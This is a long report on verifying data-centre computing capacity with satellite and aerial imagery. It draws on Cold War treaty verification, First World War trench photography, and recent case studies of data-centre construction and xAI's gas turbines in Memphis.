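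An agreement on computing capacity could follow the same approach and limit cooling equipment or substations instead of chips. It could also exempt ordinary data centres if their cooling equipment is visibly too small for racks that draw 100 kilowatts each. Because newer chips do more arithmetic for the same power, the limit would have to come down every few years.

An episode from the U.S. Senate record shows how counting can go wrong even when the objects are in plain view. In 1973 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building extra silos of a different design. Moscow explained that they were control posts for launching missiles from other silos. The explanation was true, but the pictures had not established what the silos were for, and Washington did not close the matter until early 1977, after further talks and more intelligence.

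The other episode concerned the definition of a "heavy" missile. The Interim Agreement barred the conversion of launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones, but the two sides never agreed on what "heavy" meant. On the last day of the talks, the Americans announced their own definition, which the Soviet delegation did not accept. The Soviet Union later deployed the SS-19, a missile large enough to worry American officials, and the State Department had to acknowledge that this was not a violation. A declaration of "100 MW" that doesn't specify whether it means IT power or facility power could cause the same problem, because the owner is not bound by the verifier's reading of the figure.

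### Opening the roof on request

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including mobile missiles kept under roofs. Road-mobile missiles with longer ranges remained legal, and the Soviet Union assembled one with a stage that looked similar to a stage of a banned missile. It could therefore plausibly have hidden banned missiles at a base for the longer-range ones.

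The treaty (Reagan Library, 1987) gave each side the right to request a display of these longer-range missiles at one of the other's bases. The host had six hours from the request to open the roofs of all the fixed launcher shelters and move every missile, on its launcher, into the open. Everything had to stay that way until 12 hours after the request, so a satellite had at least six hours to take a picture. Each side could make six requests a year, for one base at a time. The right would last until a treaty reducing strategic arms entered into force, or for three years at most.

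The INF Treaty dropped the word "deliberate" from the ban on concealment, so a complaint no longer depended on intent. In return, it allowed the shelters and other cover that missile units normally used within their deployment areas.

Data halls do not have sliding roofs, and even if a roof could be opened, satellites would see the racks but not which chips were in them. The INF method suits smaller enclosures better. If designers allowed for it, an owner could open louvres above indoor chillers or uncover a cooling yard within six hours. Six hours, compared with the minimum of 72 for an Open Skies flight, is probably too little time to disconnect and remove heavy equipment. The verifier could time a request to suit its satellites, but cloud might still block the view and waste one of its six requests.

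None of these treaties is in force today. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002, according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. The INF Treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, after the United States accused Russia of violating it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. China was never a party to any of them. Negotiators of an agreement on data centres would have to write new clauses on satellites and get China to accept such clauses for the first time.

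### What a verifier can buy

The United States has allowed private companies to operate imaging satellites only since 1992. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* describes what these companies offer in 2026. Planet has about 200 satellites and photographs much of the Earth every day. Vantor has only ten, but they can make out an object the size of a cutting board, return to an important place 15 times a day, and deliver a picture in as little as 15 minutes. Igor Morić, a researcher at Princeton University, calculates that all commercial satellites together could photograph every spot on Earth every few hours.

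According to the Federation of American Scientists, pictures cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, depending on the supplier, the area and the resolution. A verifier that bought monthly pictures of 100 campuses, at ten square kilometres per campus, would need 12,000 square kilometres a year. This would cost $180,000 at the lowest price and $3.6 million at $300 per square kilometre, which even a small state could afford. Covering all of the United Arab Emirates once, at about 84,000 square kilometres, would cost $1.3 million at the lowest price, and covering the United States would cost nearly $150 million. Sharp pictures probably cost much more than the minimum, so a search of a large country has to start with cheaper, coarser ones.

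Fifteen passes a day do not help under thick cloud. If each day had an independent 30% chance of a clear view, the probability of ten days in a row without one would be $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. Cloudy days tend to follow one another, so long gaps are more common than that. Radar can fill some of them, at least for dating the construction of a new hall, but analysts need a clear day to count fans.

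### Who can cut off the supply

A verifier that buys its pictures depends on the seller and on the seller's government. American operators need a licence from the Department of Commerce, and the government can order them, for national security reasons, to limit what they collect or sell. US law also bars them from selling pictures of Israel that are sharper than those available from other commercial sources.

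Companies sometimes choose to hold pictures back. The day after the United States and Israel began their war with Iran in 2026, Planet sent journalists its first pictures of airstrike sites. It later announced a 14-day delay on pictures of some parts of the Middle East. Scientific American notes that private satellite companies have no obligation to release their data promptly. It cites the example of The New York Times, which used satellite pictures to confirm that an American strike had hit an Iranian elementary school by mistake. Without those pictures, the public might have had only the conflicting accounts of the warring governments.

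A 14-day delay would hardly affect the monitoring of construction, but it would matter a lot if the verifier wanted to know whether a site was running this week, or if an agreement allowed only ten days to challenge a declaration. The United States would also have a conflict of interest, because Planet and Vantor are American companies and many of the largest AI data centres are on its territory. It could restrict images of sites that it had itself declared. The 1972 clauses would probably not prevent this, since stopping a company from selling an image does not interfere with another state's satellites.

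The simplest protection is to contract with suppliers in several countries, which is possible because neither Planet nor the United States has a monopoly. An agreement could also forbid its members to restrict the sale of images of declared sites. Governments would resist a wider promise, with some reason. Morić warns that too much transparency can be dangerous, because if the United States always knew where China's mobile missile launchers were, China could no longer count on being able to retaliate. A guarantee limited to declared data centres avoids most of this problem but does not help to find undeclared ones.

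### Pictures that others can check

A state with its own satellites doesn't depend on suppliers, but it may struggle to convince others of what it sees. The United States kept CORONA secret until 1995, 23 years after the last mission. Washington and Moscow also handled most complaints about SALT I privately. At the 1979 U.S. Senate hearing, Senator Edmund Muskie objected that the public heard specific charges against the Soviet Union but only general assurances in reply, and that people were more inclined to believe the charges.

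Commercial pictures are much better for this purpose because the accused owner, a neutral government and a newspaper can all buy the same picture, or order a new one from a competing supplier. Wasil and colleagues point to two precedents in nuclear verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency routinely uses satellite images to evaluate what states tell it about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. The Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group, used commercial pictures to reveal new tunnelling and drilling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site.

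Software can now alter or invent satellite images, so an openly available image may still be fake. A verifier can resolve most doubts by getting the file directly from the supplier and asking a second company to photograph the same site.

A government can use its own satellites to notice a change and commercial ones to prove it. If a secret picture shows a new row of cooling towers, the government can order a commercial picture of the same place and publish that, without revealing how sharp its own cameras are. If only the secret picture is sharp enough, as might happen in a dispute over the number of small fans on a chiller, the government has to reveal what its cameras can do or drop the accusation.

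## How First World War armies mapped trenches from repeated photographs

A verifier with regular pictures still has to turn them into a record that others can use and check. Armies worked out much of the method during the First World War on the Western Front, the line of trenches across Belgium and northern France. In 1914 a few airmen took occasional pictures, some with their own cameras. By 1918 the British aimed to photograph the German trenches every five days, and trained staff compared each new set with the last.

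### From five photographs to hundreds of thousands of prints

The French army was better prepared than the British. It had three photographic sections by the time it mobilised, according to Finnegan's *Shooting the Front*, a history of Allied air reconnaissance. Their officers still had trouble getting anyone to use the photographs. Smithsonian magazine's *Neuve-Chapelle, France Was the First Town Ever Mapped From Aerial Photos* reports that when Captain Georges Bellenger offered his superior pictures for making maps, the superior replied that he "already had a map".

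Attitudes to aerial photography changed once the armies dug in. An observer in a moving aircraft could count columns of troops on a road, but he could not accurately sketch a branching trench system. In January 1915 the Royal Flying Corps (RFC), the air arm of the British Army, studied the French photographic organisation and set up its own experimental section. To use the section's first camera, an observer had to lean out into the wind and perform eleven operations for the first picture and ten for each one after it. By the summer the RFC had a semi-automatic camera that crews fixed to the aircraft.

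The table gives some dated figures for the British effort, all from the Western Front Association's *Aerial Photography*.

| Date | Scale of the work |
|---|---|
| 15 September 1914 | One pilot took five photographs of German guns on the Aisne |
| By the end of February 1915 | Airmen had photographed the German trenches facing the First Army to a depth of 640 to 1,370 metres |
| July to November 1916 | The RFC took over 19,000 photographs, which yielded about 430,000 prints |
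| From October 1916 | An army printing section at Amiens could make 5,000 prints a day |

In the second half of 1916 the Royal Flying Corps was taking about 125 photographs a day and distributing about 22 copies of each. Other armies worked in a similar way. *Forgotten and Lost* (Stichelbaut, 2015), a guide to the surviving archives, dates systematic photography along the front from the end of 1915 and calls it an "almost industrial process". One museum in Brussels holds 48,511 prints, most taken by Belgian crews over their own short sector. The collection has up to 117 photographs per square kilometre in some municipalities.

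The Germans entered the war well ahead of the British in measuring ground from photographs. Their observers also had to learn to read the pictures, because people lose their sense of depth above about 400 metres. German History Intersections' *Cartographic Aerial Photo (1917)* explains that they learned to recognise points and lines as tanks, infantry or artillery. German maps were apparently weaker. His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Report on Survey on the Western Front 1914-1918*, the official British account, calls captured maps disappointing because for most of the war the Germans copied French or British maps or drew conventional lines for the shape of the ground. This is an opponent's verdict and mostly concerns hills, so it is weak evidence of how well German interpreters read trenches.

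### Neuve Chapelle, March 1915

The British first used aerial photographs to plan a battle at Neuve Chapelle, in northern France. The work began with Lieutenant Charles Darley, an observer in the Royal Flying Corps. By January 1915 he had joined his photographs into a mosaic of the German lines, marked what he recognised, and drawn a trench map for his own use. His squadron commander took the map to a corps headquarters, where it aroused interest. Darley noted that the photographs were "meaningless to most officers", but that anyone used to maps could read his drawing.

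Draughtsmen then traced the trenches from a fuller set of photographs onto large-scale outline maps. (Accounts differ on whether the scale was 1:5,000 or 1:8,000.) Each attacking corps received about 1,500 copies. The planners also chose artillery targets from the defended points they could see, and inferred the likely route of German reinforcements from the direction of the communication trenches, which connected the front line with the rear.

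The attack began on 10 March, and the British held the village before noon. Several German strong points then stopped them, including one by a bridge and another by a group of houses. The map did not show that these places could hold up an advance, because the Germans had not manned them before the attack. Mist also kept the airmen from directing the guns properly. After three days the two sides had lost more than 20,000 men, and the British had gained little beyond the village. The photographs showed the trenches accurately, but they could not show troops who had not yet arrived. A verifier looking at a finished data hall with no chips in it would have much the same problem.

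Smithsonian magazine's claim that this was the first town ever mapped from aerial photographs is doubtful. The French had already sent the British commander a map of German positions made the same way.

### Turning photographs into maps

By 1918 the British intended, weather permitting, to photograph the trench system to a depth of 2.7 kilometres every five days and the area with the German guns every ten. They took photographs more often before an attack. At Messines in 1917 they photographed the defences every day of the bombardment and the known gun positions every two days. The crews pointed the camera straight down and overlapped the pictures to avoid gaps.

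The photographic sections recorded every negative in the History of Coverage. They numbered each picture and listed its date, time, place, height, light and camera settings. Clerks drew the outline of each picture on a map and linked it to a card index. An interpreter who noticed something odd could look up every earlier picture of the same spot.

#### Correcting the tilt

Aircraft rarely flew perfectly level, and a tilted camera records the far side of a field at a smaller scale than the near side. To correct this, the surveyors needed points that they could find both on the photograph and on the ground. If the ground is flat, two equations connect a point $(x, y)$ on the photograph with its true position $(X, Y)$ on the map:

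$$X = \frac{ax + by + c}{gx + hy + 1}, \qquad Y = \frac{dx + ey + f}{gx + hy + 1}$$

Each known point supplies two equations, so four points are enough to find the eight unknown numbers, $a$ to $h$, provided that no three of the points lie on one line.

Armies used drawing and optical methods instead of doing this algebra for each trench. Most British draughtsmen relied on straight lines staying straight in a tilted photograph. They chose four points that appeared on both the photograph and the map, so that two lines joining them in the photograph crossed at the trench junction they wanted to place. The same lines drawn on the map crossed at its true position. The surveyors of the Fourth Army had a quicker method. They projected the negative onto a screen marked with four known points, tilted the screen until the image fitted the points, and photographed the result. This worked for tilts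 of up to four degrees. The French often used a small prism that let a draughtsman see the photograph and the map on top of each other, but it strained the eyes.

The surveyors could fix the positions of few points behind the German lines, so they depended on old French and Belgian land-ownership plans. These plans also had errors, so when a photograph and a plan disagreed, somebody had to judge which was wrong.

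Without known points, even excellent pictures could be useless for mapping. In 1917 the Germans withdrew to new trenches, the Hindenburg Line, and the RFC took many hundreds of photographs of them from low altitude. According to the report from His Majesty's Stationery Office, the mapmakers could not use any of these photographs because the ground had too little detail to show where each one belonged. They had repeatedly asked for high-altitude pictures, which would have covered enough ground to include several known points, but got them only later. Similarly, an analyst with a sharp picture of a cooling yard needs a wider one to see which building the yard serves.

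#### Seeing depth and recording change

An interpreter can see the relief of the ground by viewing two overlapping photographs in a stereoscope, which shows each eye a picture taken from a slightly different place. The brain merges the two flat pictures into one with depth, so banks and ditches stand out. Using a pair also made it possible to correct distortions caused by uneven ground, which the four-point method could not do.

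The interpreter then compared the new prints with the old ones and marked what had changed. From 1917 an intelligence section with each corps's squadron did this as soon as the plates were developed, and sent annotated proofs to headquarters within 30 minutes. Another section at corps headquarters spent two or three days studying the photographs more carefully.

Printed maps took much longer to revise, about two weeks in 1915 and four weeks in 1916, by which time the trenches had changed again. Officers therefore corrected their maps by hand from photographs or from written summaries with grid references. These references were short codes that located a point to within about five metres if the underlying map was accurate. During the battle of Loos in September 1915, one section worked through the night to print each day's changes. Over the war, one 1:20,000 sheet went through at least nine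 editions.

With so many editions, later users could not easily tell which parts of a sheet were reliable. The army eventually ordered a "Sheet History" for every sheet, recording the sheet's sources and their quality. The order came so late that nobody could reconstruct many of the histories. A verifier should keep such a file from the first picture of a site, particularly since the people who argue about the site years later may not be the ones who measured it.

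### Reading indirect signs

In July 1914, before the war began, an RFC photographer named Frederick Laws took pictures of a parade in Wiltshire. The developed photographs showed a sergeant major chasing a stray dog off the parade ground. They also showed the tracks of both in the grass, where the crushed blades reflected light at a different angle. Much wartime interpretation relied on marks like these, which people left unintentionally.

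At first interpreters learned on the job. Alan Lloyd, an intelligence officer, lectured to resting troops on how to read photographs and turned his notes into what was probably the first British guide, published in November 1916. By March 1917 the army was issuing a standard guide to every battalion. The General Staff's *Illustrations to Accompany Notes on the Interpretation of Aeroplane Photographs* has 46 plates, including good photographs for beginners and examples of correct and incorrect marking.

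One plate demonstrates why shadows matter. Seen from straight above and without shadows, a shell hole, a mound, a haystack, a bush and an anti-aircraft gun position are all just circles. With shadows they look quite different. For an upright object on level ground, the shadow also gives the height:

$$\text{height} = \text{length of shadow} \times \tan(\text{angle of the sun above the horizon})$$

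With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, an object that casts a three-metre shadow is about 1.7 metres high. Shadows can also mislead, because hills look like hollows unless viewers hold the print with the shadows falling towards them. Herbert Ives, who had run the experimental department of the American air service's photographic branch, gives this warning in the chapter *The Interpretation Of Aerial Photographs* of his book *Airplane Photography*.

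Freshly dug earth, or spoil, was hard to hide, especially in chalk country, where it showed up white against the grass. Barbed wire could reveal where a trench was planned, because soldiers sometimes put up the wire before digging behind it. Tracks were especially useful because they showed which places people used. A path that stopped at a haystack suggested an observation post, and many paths meeting at one house suggested a headquarters.

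Sometimes a photograph had to be taken at a particular time. In 1917 a German mortar was troubling a company of the Royal Scots, and it was too well hidden to show in routine photographs. The company commander asked for a picture at dawn, when the crew would have left tracks in the dew. The tracks showed where the mortar was, and British guns silenced it. A verifier could similarly order a thermal image for a cold night, when warm exhaust stands out best.

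#### Checking photographs against other evidence

German guns were the most important targets, and in most cases the photographs did not show them directly. The British had two other ways to find them. In sound ranging, microphones at known places recorded when the noise of a gun arrived, and the differences in time gave its position. In flash spotting, observers at several posts took bearings on the flash. If the gun was visible in a photograph, the photograph settled the matter. Otherwise the staff usually took a weighted mean. Suppose that sound ranging put a gun 40 metres east of a reference point and flash spotting put it 20 metres east. If the staff trusted flash spotting three times as much, they would mark the gun at

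$$\frac{1 \times 40 + 3 \times 20}{4} = 25\ \text{metres}$$

Early in the war the staff did not consider a position final without a photograph, but they gave photographs less weight as the other methods proved reliable. In 1916 each army held a weekly conference at which gunners, airmen, surveyors and intelligence officers agreed on how confident they were about every position on the list.

Before the Canadian attack on Vimy Ridge in April 1917, this kind of work correctly identified 173 of an estimated 212 German guns, or 82%. The Western Front Association attributes much of the success to aerial photography, but it was used with other methods, so its exact contribution can't be determined.

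### Camouflage and dummy works

Soldiers soon learned to hide from the camera. A Canadian gunner described how his crew stopped firing when a German aircraft came over, covered the guns with branches and stood still without looking up, because faces showed up light in photographs. On the Somme in 1916, the German artillery began to rely more on concealment than on protection, and moved so often that British lists of its positions were out of date almost as soon as they were printed.

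But hiding something often leaves a new mark. *Camera Versus Camouflage*, a newspaper article from October 1918, gives several examples. Gunners who covered a battery with turf left bare chalk where they had cut the turf. Canvas laid over a pit to trap tanks looked like solid ground, but the wheel tracks of ordinary traffic went around it. During a thaw, small patches of snow might remain on the tarpaulins over the guns.

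Fresh snow also helped interpreters tell real works from dummies, several of which appear in the General Staff's plates. Ives's chapter *The Interpretation Of Aerial Photographs* points out that footprints in snow reveal which trenches and batteries are in use, and that black smudges show where guns have fired. An army could easily build a dummy in the shape of a battery, but to make it look active, soldiers had to keep walking to it, supplying it and firing from it, or at least fake the marks again after every snowfall.

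The most important case came during the Third Battle of Ypres in 1917. The Germans had stopped relying on continuous trenches and placed men in shell holes that looked like thousands of others. In late July, reports of tracks leading to particular holes began to appear in intelligence summaries. By 28 August the commander of the Royal Flying Corps reported that photographs clearly showed a defensive position, and that the paths behind the occupied holes had first drawn attention to it. The British then moved their barrages onto the shell holes.

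These successes make camouflage seem to have failed more often than it did, because the histories mostly record the positions that somebody found, not the guns that stayed hidden until the end of the war. Comparing photographs could also reveal only changes made after the first one was taken. If the digging was finished and the grass had grown back by then, there was no change to see.

### The dugouts of the Somme

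The Germans had been fortifying their positions on the Somme since the autumn of 1914. By the end of May 1916 the RFC had photographed all three German defensive lines, and during the preliminary bombardment it photographed the first two again to check the damage. The pictures could show a collapsed trench or a gap in the wire, but not the soldiers waiting underground, many of them in dugouts six metres or more below the surface. When the British infantry attacked on 1 July, enough of these men carried their machine guns up to stop the attack along much of the front, and more than 19,000 British soldiers died that day.

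Interpreters could work out the depth of an open trench from its shadow in a photograph, but they could see only the entrance to a dugout. A dugout two metres down and one nine metres down might have the same entrance. A stereoscope did not help, since it gives depth only for surfaces that appear in both pictures. The spoil was also an unreliable guide to depth, because its volume depended on the size of the rooms too, and soldiers could spread it along the trench or carry it away.

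Evidence about the depth of German dugouts had to come from people who had been inside them. Before the attack, prisoners and raiding parties had told British staffs that some dugouts were deep, but these reports came from scattered points on a long front and did not establish how many dugouts the bombardment had destroyed. The mistake was therefore partly one of judgement, because a visibly wrecked trench made it easy to assume that the shelter beneath it was wrecked as well.

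After an advance, the British could compare their photographs with the captured positions. The General Staff's plates include construction drawings of captured emplacements near Fricourt, on the Somme battlefield. On another occasion, somebody built a model of a captured mortar position from a cigarette tin, a matchbox and some cement before salvage parties could remove the mortar. The builder dusted the model with table salt to make it look like earth in a photograph, then photographed it from above. The corps staffs were sent copies at once so they could compare them with similar shapes opposite their own lines.

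### From trenches to data centres

A verifier could adopt most of these methods. Regular coverage should be easier because data centres change much more slowly than trenches. A finding based on changes between two dated pictures is also much easier to defend than a guess from a single one. The verifier could also publish a guide to what chillers, generators and substations look like from above, with examples of common mistakes. The owner of a declared site could then see how an analyst reached a conclusion and point out any errors.

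The hardest part to copy is the model with the table salt. Wartime interpreters could check their conclusions when their own infantry captured the ground, sometimes within days, and correct the guide. An analyst who estimates that a data centre draws 100 MW may never find out whether the estimate was right. An agreement could provide some of these checks by having owners open one site of each common design and show what equipment it contains. Analysts could practise on those sites before judging others.

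In January 1918 the British army decided that a map of its own trenches need not be secret unless it showed something an air photograph could not. Data centre owners could usefully apply the same test to their declarations. They would have little reason to withhold the number of cooling towers on a site, but could still have good reason to keep the rack layout confidential.

The RFC did not need permission to fly over German trenches, but the Germans shot at its aircraft, hid whatever they could, and supplied no list of their guns. A verifier working under an agreement may have to ask for access, but in return it can get rules against concealment and a declaration to compare with its pictures.

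British gunners also had a different purpose from a verifier's. They wanted targets and could accept wasting some shells on an empty position, whereas a verifier that accuses an innocent owner may damage the whole agreement. Finding 173 of 212 guns at Vimy was a great success by military standards. But a verifier would also need to know how many positions the Canadians had marked where there was no gun, which that figure leaves out.

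## Following a data centre from cleared ground to finished building

A verifier can often start watching a declared data centre before the builders have poured any concrete, whereas the Canadians at Vimy were looking for guns that the Germans had already dug in. Most large data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, so there is time to compare the site with the owner's description repeatedly. By the second year, a roof will hide some of what the earlier pictures show.

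The Federation of American Scientists lists the visible stages in order but does not say when to check for them. The intervals in the table are suggestions, based mainly on the speed of construction at Ajman.

| Stage | What it looks like from above | Resolution needed | How often to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing and laying out | Bare, levelled earth, then fences, storage units and the outline of the halls | 10 m for the clearing, 50 cm for the rest | Every clear free image |
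| Foundations | A dark layer of asphalt or waterproofing, then pale concrete over it | 10 m for the extent, 50 cm or finer for the pattern | Every two weeks |
| Steel frame | Thin metal lines and their shadows on the concrete | 50 cm or finer | Every two weeks |
| Roof | A large, flat, pale surface | 10 m | Every clear free image |
| Cladding | Outer walls, which hardly show from directly overhead | 50 cm, taken at a slant | Once or twice |
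| Cooling, generators and substation | Rows of boxes beside the halls or on the roof, and a grey slab with transformers | 50 cm, or 30 cm for small fans | Every two to four weeks |
| Commissioning | Building materials leave and staff cars arrive, with little other change | 50 cm, plus thermal images | Monthly |

The stages overlap. Builders may be putting up steel at one end of a hall while the other end is still sand, so an analyst should record the state of each part of the site separately. Progress also seems to slow once the roof is on, because most of the remaining work happens indoors. At Ajman, the builders took about 13 months from breaking ground to a mostly finished roof, and the owner allowed about another 13 for the rest.

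The intervals should be shorter for a faster project. The sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1,000 MW of facility power. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for its second Memphis-area site, Colossus 2.

### Using free pictures to decide when to buy

Epoch AI uses free Sentinel-2 images to see when builders clear land and finish roofs, and has also used them to measure the land area of three campuses, including Abilene. It buys sharper images to study the cooling equipment. A recent sharp image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars.

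A verifier could turn this habit into a rule. It would outline the declared site on a map, compare each clear Sentinel-2 image with the last, and order a sharp picture whenever something inside the outline changed. It should also order one when the owner makes an announcement. A verifier that can afford 24 sharp pictures over two years would get one a month on a fixed schedule. If it used the free Sentinel-2 images to decide when to order, it could instead take two during the clearing, ten while the foundations and steel are uncovered, and twelve while the outdoor equipment arrives.

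Where the land was green before, software can do the first check. Healthy plants reflect a lot of near-infrared light and little red light, and Sentinel-2 records both. The usual measure of greenness is the normalised difference vegetation index:

$$\text{NDVI} = \frac{\text{near-infrared} - \text{red}}{\text{near-infrared} + \text{red}}$$

A field that reflects 45% of near-infrared light and 5% of red scores 0.8 on the index. If bulldozers strip it to soil that reflects 25% of near-infrared and 20% of red, the score falls to about 0.1. A harvest also lowers the score, so the comparison should be with the same season of an earlier year, as in Janosov's *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*. The index is little use at a place like Ajman, where most of the ground was already bare.

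### The weeks before the roof closes

The inside of a data hall is visible from above only briefly, after the foundations are laid and before the roof is closed. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the foundations could show how many rows of racks the owner plans, which would help estimate the site's capacity. The Federation did not try this at Ajman, so nobody knows yet how well the method would work there.

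Overhead images of the concrete floor could plausibly reveal how the racks will be laid out. If rows of racks and the aisles between them repeat every three metres, each repetition covers six pixels at a resolution of 50 centimetres. One of Khazna's 5 MW halls needs 50 racks at 100 kilowatts each, or 500 at 10 kilowatts each, and those two layouts should look very different. But the concrete may not show the layout, because builders can run the pipes and cables overhead and leave the floor blank. The owner can also install more powerful racks later in the same rows. The number of halls is probably easier to check than the number of racks, since the walls between halls need their own foundations.

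The verifier has to choose a revisit interval that makes it unlikely to miss this window. Suppose that the pattern on the floor is visible for eight weeks and that each attempt has an independent 30% chance of a clear view. With $n$ attempts, the probability of at least one clear picture is

$$1 - 0.7^{\,n}$$

Two attempts, one every four weeks, give a 51% chance of at least one clear image. Trying every two weeks raises the chance to 76%, and trying weekly raises it to 94%. The real chances are somewhat lower, because cloudy days cluster. In the Emirates, where the sky is usually clear, an attempt every two weeks is plenty. In a rainy region even weekly attempts may fail, and radar can't replace optical images if the pattern is too fine for radar to resolve.

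A verifier who starts too late can still search the imagery suppliers' archives. Old pictures are generally easier to get than new ones, but the archives may have none of the site from the weeks that matter.

### Announcements and pictures at Ajman

The Federation's 2026 study follows the Ajman site through eight pictures, taken from May 2024 to November 2025, and compares them with the company's announcements.

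| Date | Khazna's announcements | What the pictures show |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | None yet | Two fenced construction yards with vehicles, materials and white storage units |
| Mid-October 2024 | Ground already broken, opening by the third quarter of 2025 | The outline of the site and a strip of disturbed ground |
| 3 April 2025 | | Foundations incomplete, with large stretches of bare ground in the east |
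| 21 April 2025 | Steel structures complete, first phase due in December 2026 | No picture |
| 28 May and 10 June 2025 | | Pale material, probably concrete slabs, over a dark layer |
| 22 August 2025 | | Steel nearly complete, but foundations still exposed at the eastern end |
| 13 November 2025 | | Much of the roof in place |

The claim about breaking ground was true. The construction yards were in place at least five months before the announcement, early enough for a verifier to ask what they were for.

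The opening date was much less reliable. In *The largest single building data center in the UAE at 100MW* (2024), Khazna promised completion in 15 months and operation by the third quarter of 2025. Cabral (2024) reported the same quarter after interviewing the company's chief executive. Fifteen months from October 2024 is January 2026, so the completion and operation dates are consistent only if Khazna was counting from an earlier start or planned to open some halls before finishing the rest. Neither was likely for a site that was still mostly bare ground, given how long such projects usually take.

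By April 2025 Khazna was giving December 2026 as the date for the first phase. S&P Global (2025) reported in October that the company expected to open in the second half of 2026, consistent with that date. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a database page updated on 18 November 2026, still lists Ajman as due in December, more than a year late. In the meantime the site had received a certification, described in Uptime Institute's *Khazna Awarded Uptime Tier III Certification of Design Documents*, but it covered only the drawings and was not evidence of how much Khazna had built.

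#### What "steel structures" meant

Two trade publications, Gulf Construction and MEED, published Khazna's statement that the steel structures were complete. The Federation's analyst concluded that this could not be right, because the foundations had not been finished 18 days earlier.

The study has no pictures taken between 3 April and 28 May, so it has none from the day of the claim. The conclusion is still fairly safe, because it would have been very hard to finish the foundations and put up a frame over such a large area in 18 days, and the later pictures show the steel nearing completion only in August. A Sentinel-2 image from around 21 April would probably have helped. The building site covers about a thousand Sentinel-2 pixels, enough to show whether the eastern part was still bare, though not to show the beams.

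The analyst is unsure what Khazna meant by "steel structures". It may have meant something other than the thin metal framework in the pictures, or parts that had not reached the site. Because the company was using a modular design, it might, for example, have meant that a factory had finished making the steel. The pictures are good evidence that the frame was not standing in April, but weaker evidence that Khazna's statement was false. They can't show whether the company timed the statement to look ahead of schedule, as the study also suggests.

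An agreement could avoid this kind of argument by defining milestones that are visible in overhead images. For example, "the roof covers all 20 halls" leaves much less room for interpretation than "the steel structures are complete".

#### Forecasting from a similar site

Analysts can judge a building's progress by comparing it with one they have already followed. Builders began clearing land for the first two buildings of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abu Dhabi on 9 June 2025, and by 16 November both were partly built. Epoch AI estimated that they were three to six months behind Ajman but catching up, and forecast that all three buildings would be running in December 2026.

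According to Zawya, the contractor said in early 2026 that the structures were up and mechanical, electrical and plumbing work was well under way, which fits the forecast. But when Epoch AI updated its page in November 2026, its latest sharp picture of the site was a year old. A verifier should not accept an opening date on that basis when a new picture would cost a few thousand dollars at most.

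### Counting gas turbines at Colossus

xAI skipped most of the construction sequence at Colossus. In June 2024 it began converting a former factory in Memphis, so there was no land to clear and there were no new foundations to photograph. The best outward sign of its growth was the equipment outside, especially the gas turbines that supplied electricity before the grid connection was ready.

Because turbines pollute the air, companies normally need a permit to run them, and the permit documents can serve as a declaration. On 3 January 2025 xAI applied to the Shelby County Health Department for a permit to run 15 turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center then had the site photographed from an aeroplane. The pictures, one of them dated 31 March 2025, showed 35 turbines.

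The lawyers also sent up a photographer with a hand-held thermal camera, according to Floodlight's *Inside the reporting*. The blogger Willison relays The Guardian's report that 33 of the turbines were giving off heat, although the mayor of Memphis had said only 15 were in use.

#### Whether the turbines were legal

The health department issued xAI's turbine permit on 2 July 2025, and a letter to Elon Musk from Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, cites it. E&E News' *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* confirms that no turbine on the site had a permit before then. When the aeroplane flew over, xAI had only a pending application, so it had no permitted number to exceed. The permit record therefore does not support the Federation's study, which states that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and that 35 were a clear violation.

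The main dispute was whether xAI needed a permit at all. The health department had treated the turbines as exempt, and officials cited a rule that let temporary equipment run for up to 364 days without a permit (Fortune, 2025). Patrick Anderson, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, replied in June 2025 that no such exemption covered turbines, and that more than 364 days had passed anyway.

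In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule that favours Anderson's reading. As Pallone quotes it, the agency has regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources of pollution, which cannot use the exemption for mobile engines. The photographs showed how many turbines there were, but a verifier who had announced a violation based on that number would have been relying on a legal argument that was still unsettled.

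#### What followed

The pictures did have consequences. In May 2025 the Greater Memphis Chamber announced in *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* that the turbines were being removed, though about half of those in operation would keep running until a second substation was ready in the autumn. On the day the department granted the permit, the Southern Environmental Law Center complained in *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) that xAI was still using turbines the permit did not cover. The center appealed on behalf of the NAACP (2025), a civil rights organisation, and a local group. The county's air pollution board voted six to one on 15 December to end the appeal, the Tri-State Defender reported.

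The satellite picture from 19 October 2025 shows 12 turbines, within the permitted 15. After the December hearing, the company said it had retired all the temporary turbines, according to WREG, a Memphis television station. The October picture is consistent with that statement but shows the number on only one day. A verifier would need regular pictures to check that the number stayed within the limit.

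Colossus 2 shows how often pictures need to be taken. xAI powered the site from across the state border in Mississippi, and in August 2025 its consultant told the state's regulators about a plan for 16 temporary turbines. According to court documents in Pallone's letter, there were 18 on 29 August, at least 27 by 6 January 2026, 57 by 9 May and at least 60 in June. Thirty arrived in the 46 days after 24 March. Pictures every three months would have shown the increase but might have left its date uncertain by three months. Pictures every two weeks would have shown about nine new turbines each time during those 46 days, early enough to ask the company about its plan.

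Dated pictures can also correct the written record. According to Pallone's letter, the number of turbines at the first Colossus site grew to 35 between June 2025 and March 2026, but the aerial photographs had already shown 35 in the spring of 2025.

### Telling a data centre from a warehouse

The outdoor equipment that distinguishes a finished AI data centre from a warehouse is little help early on, because builders install most of it late. When the roof has just gone on, both buildings look like large pale rectangles in a muddy field, and an analyst who has to identify one at that point should call the identification provisional.

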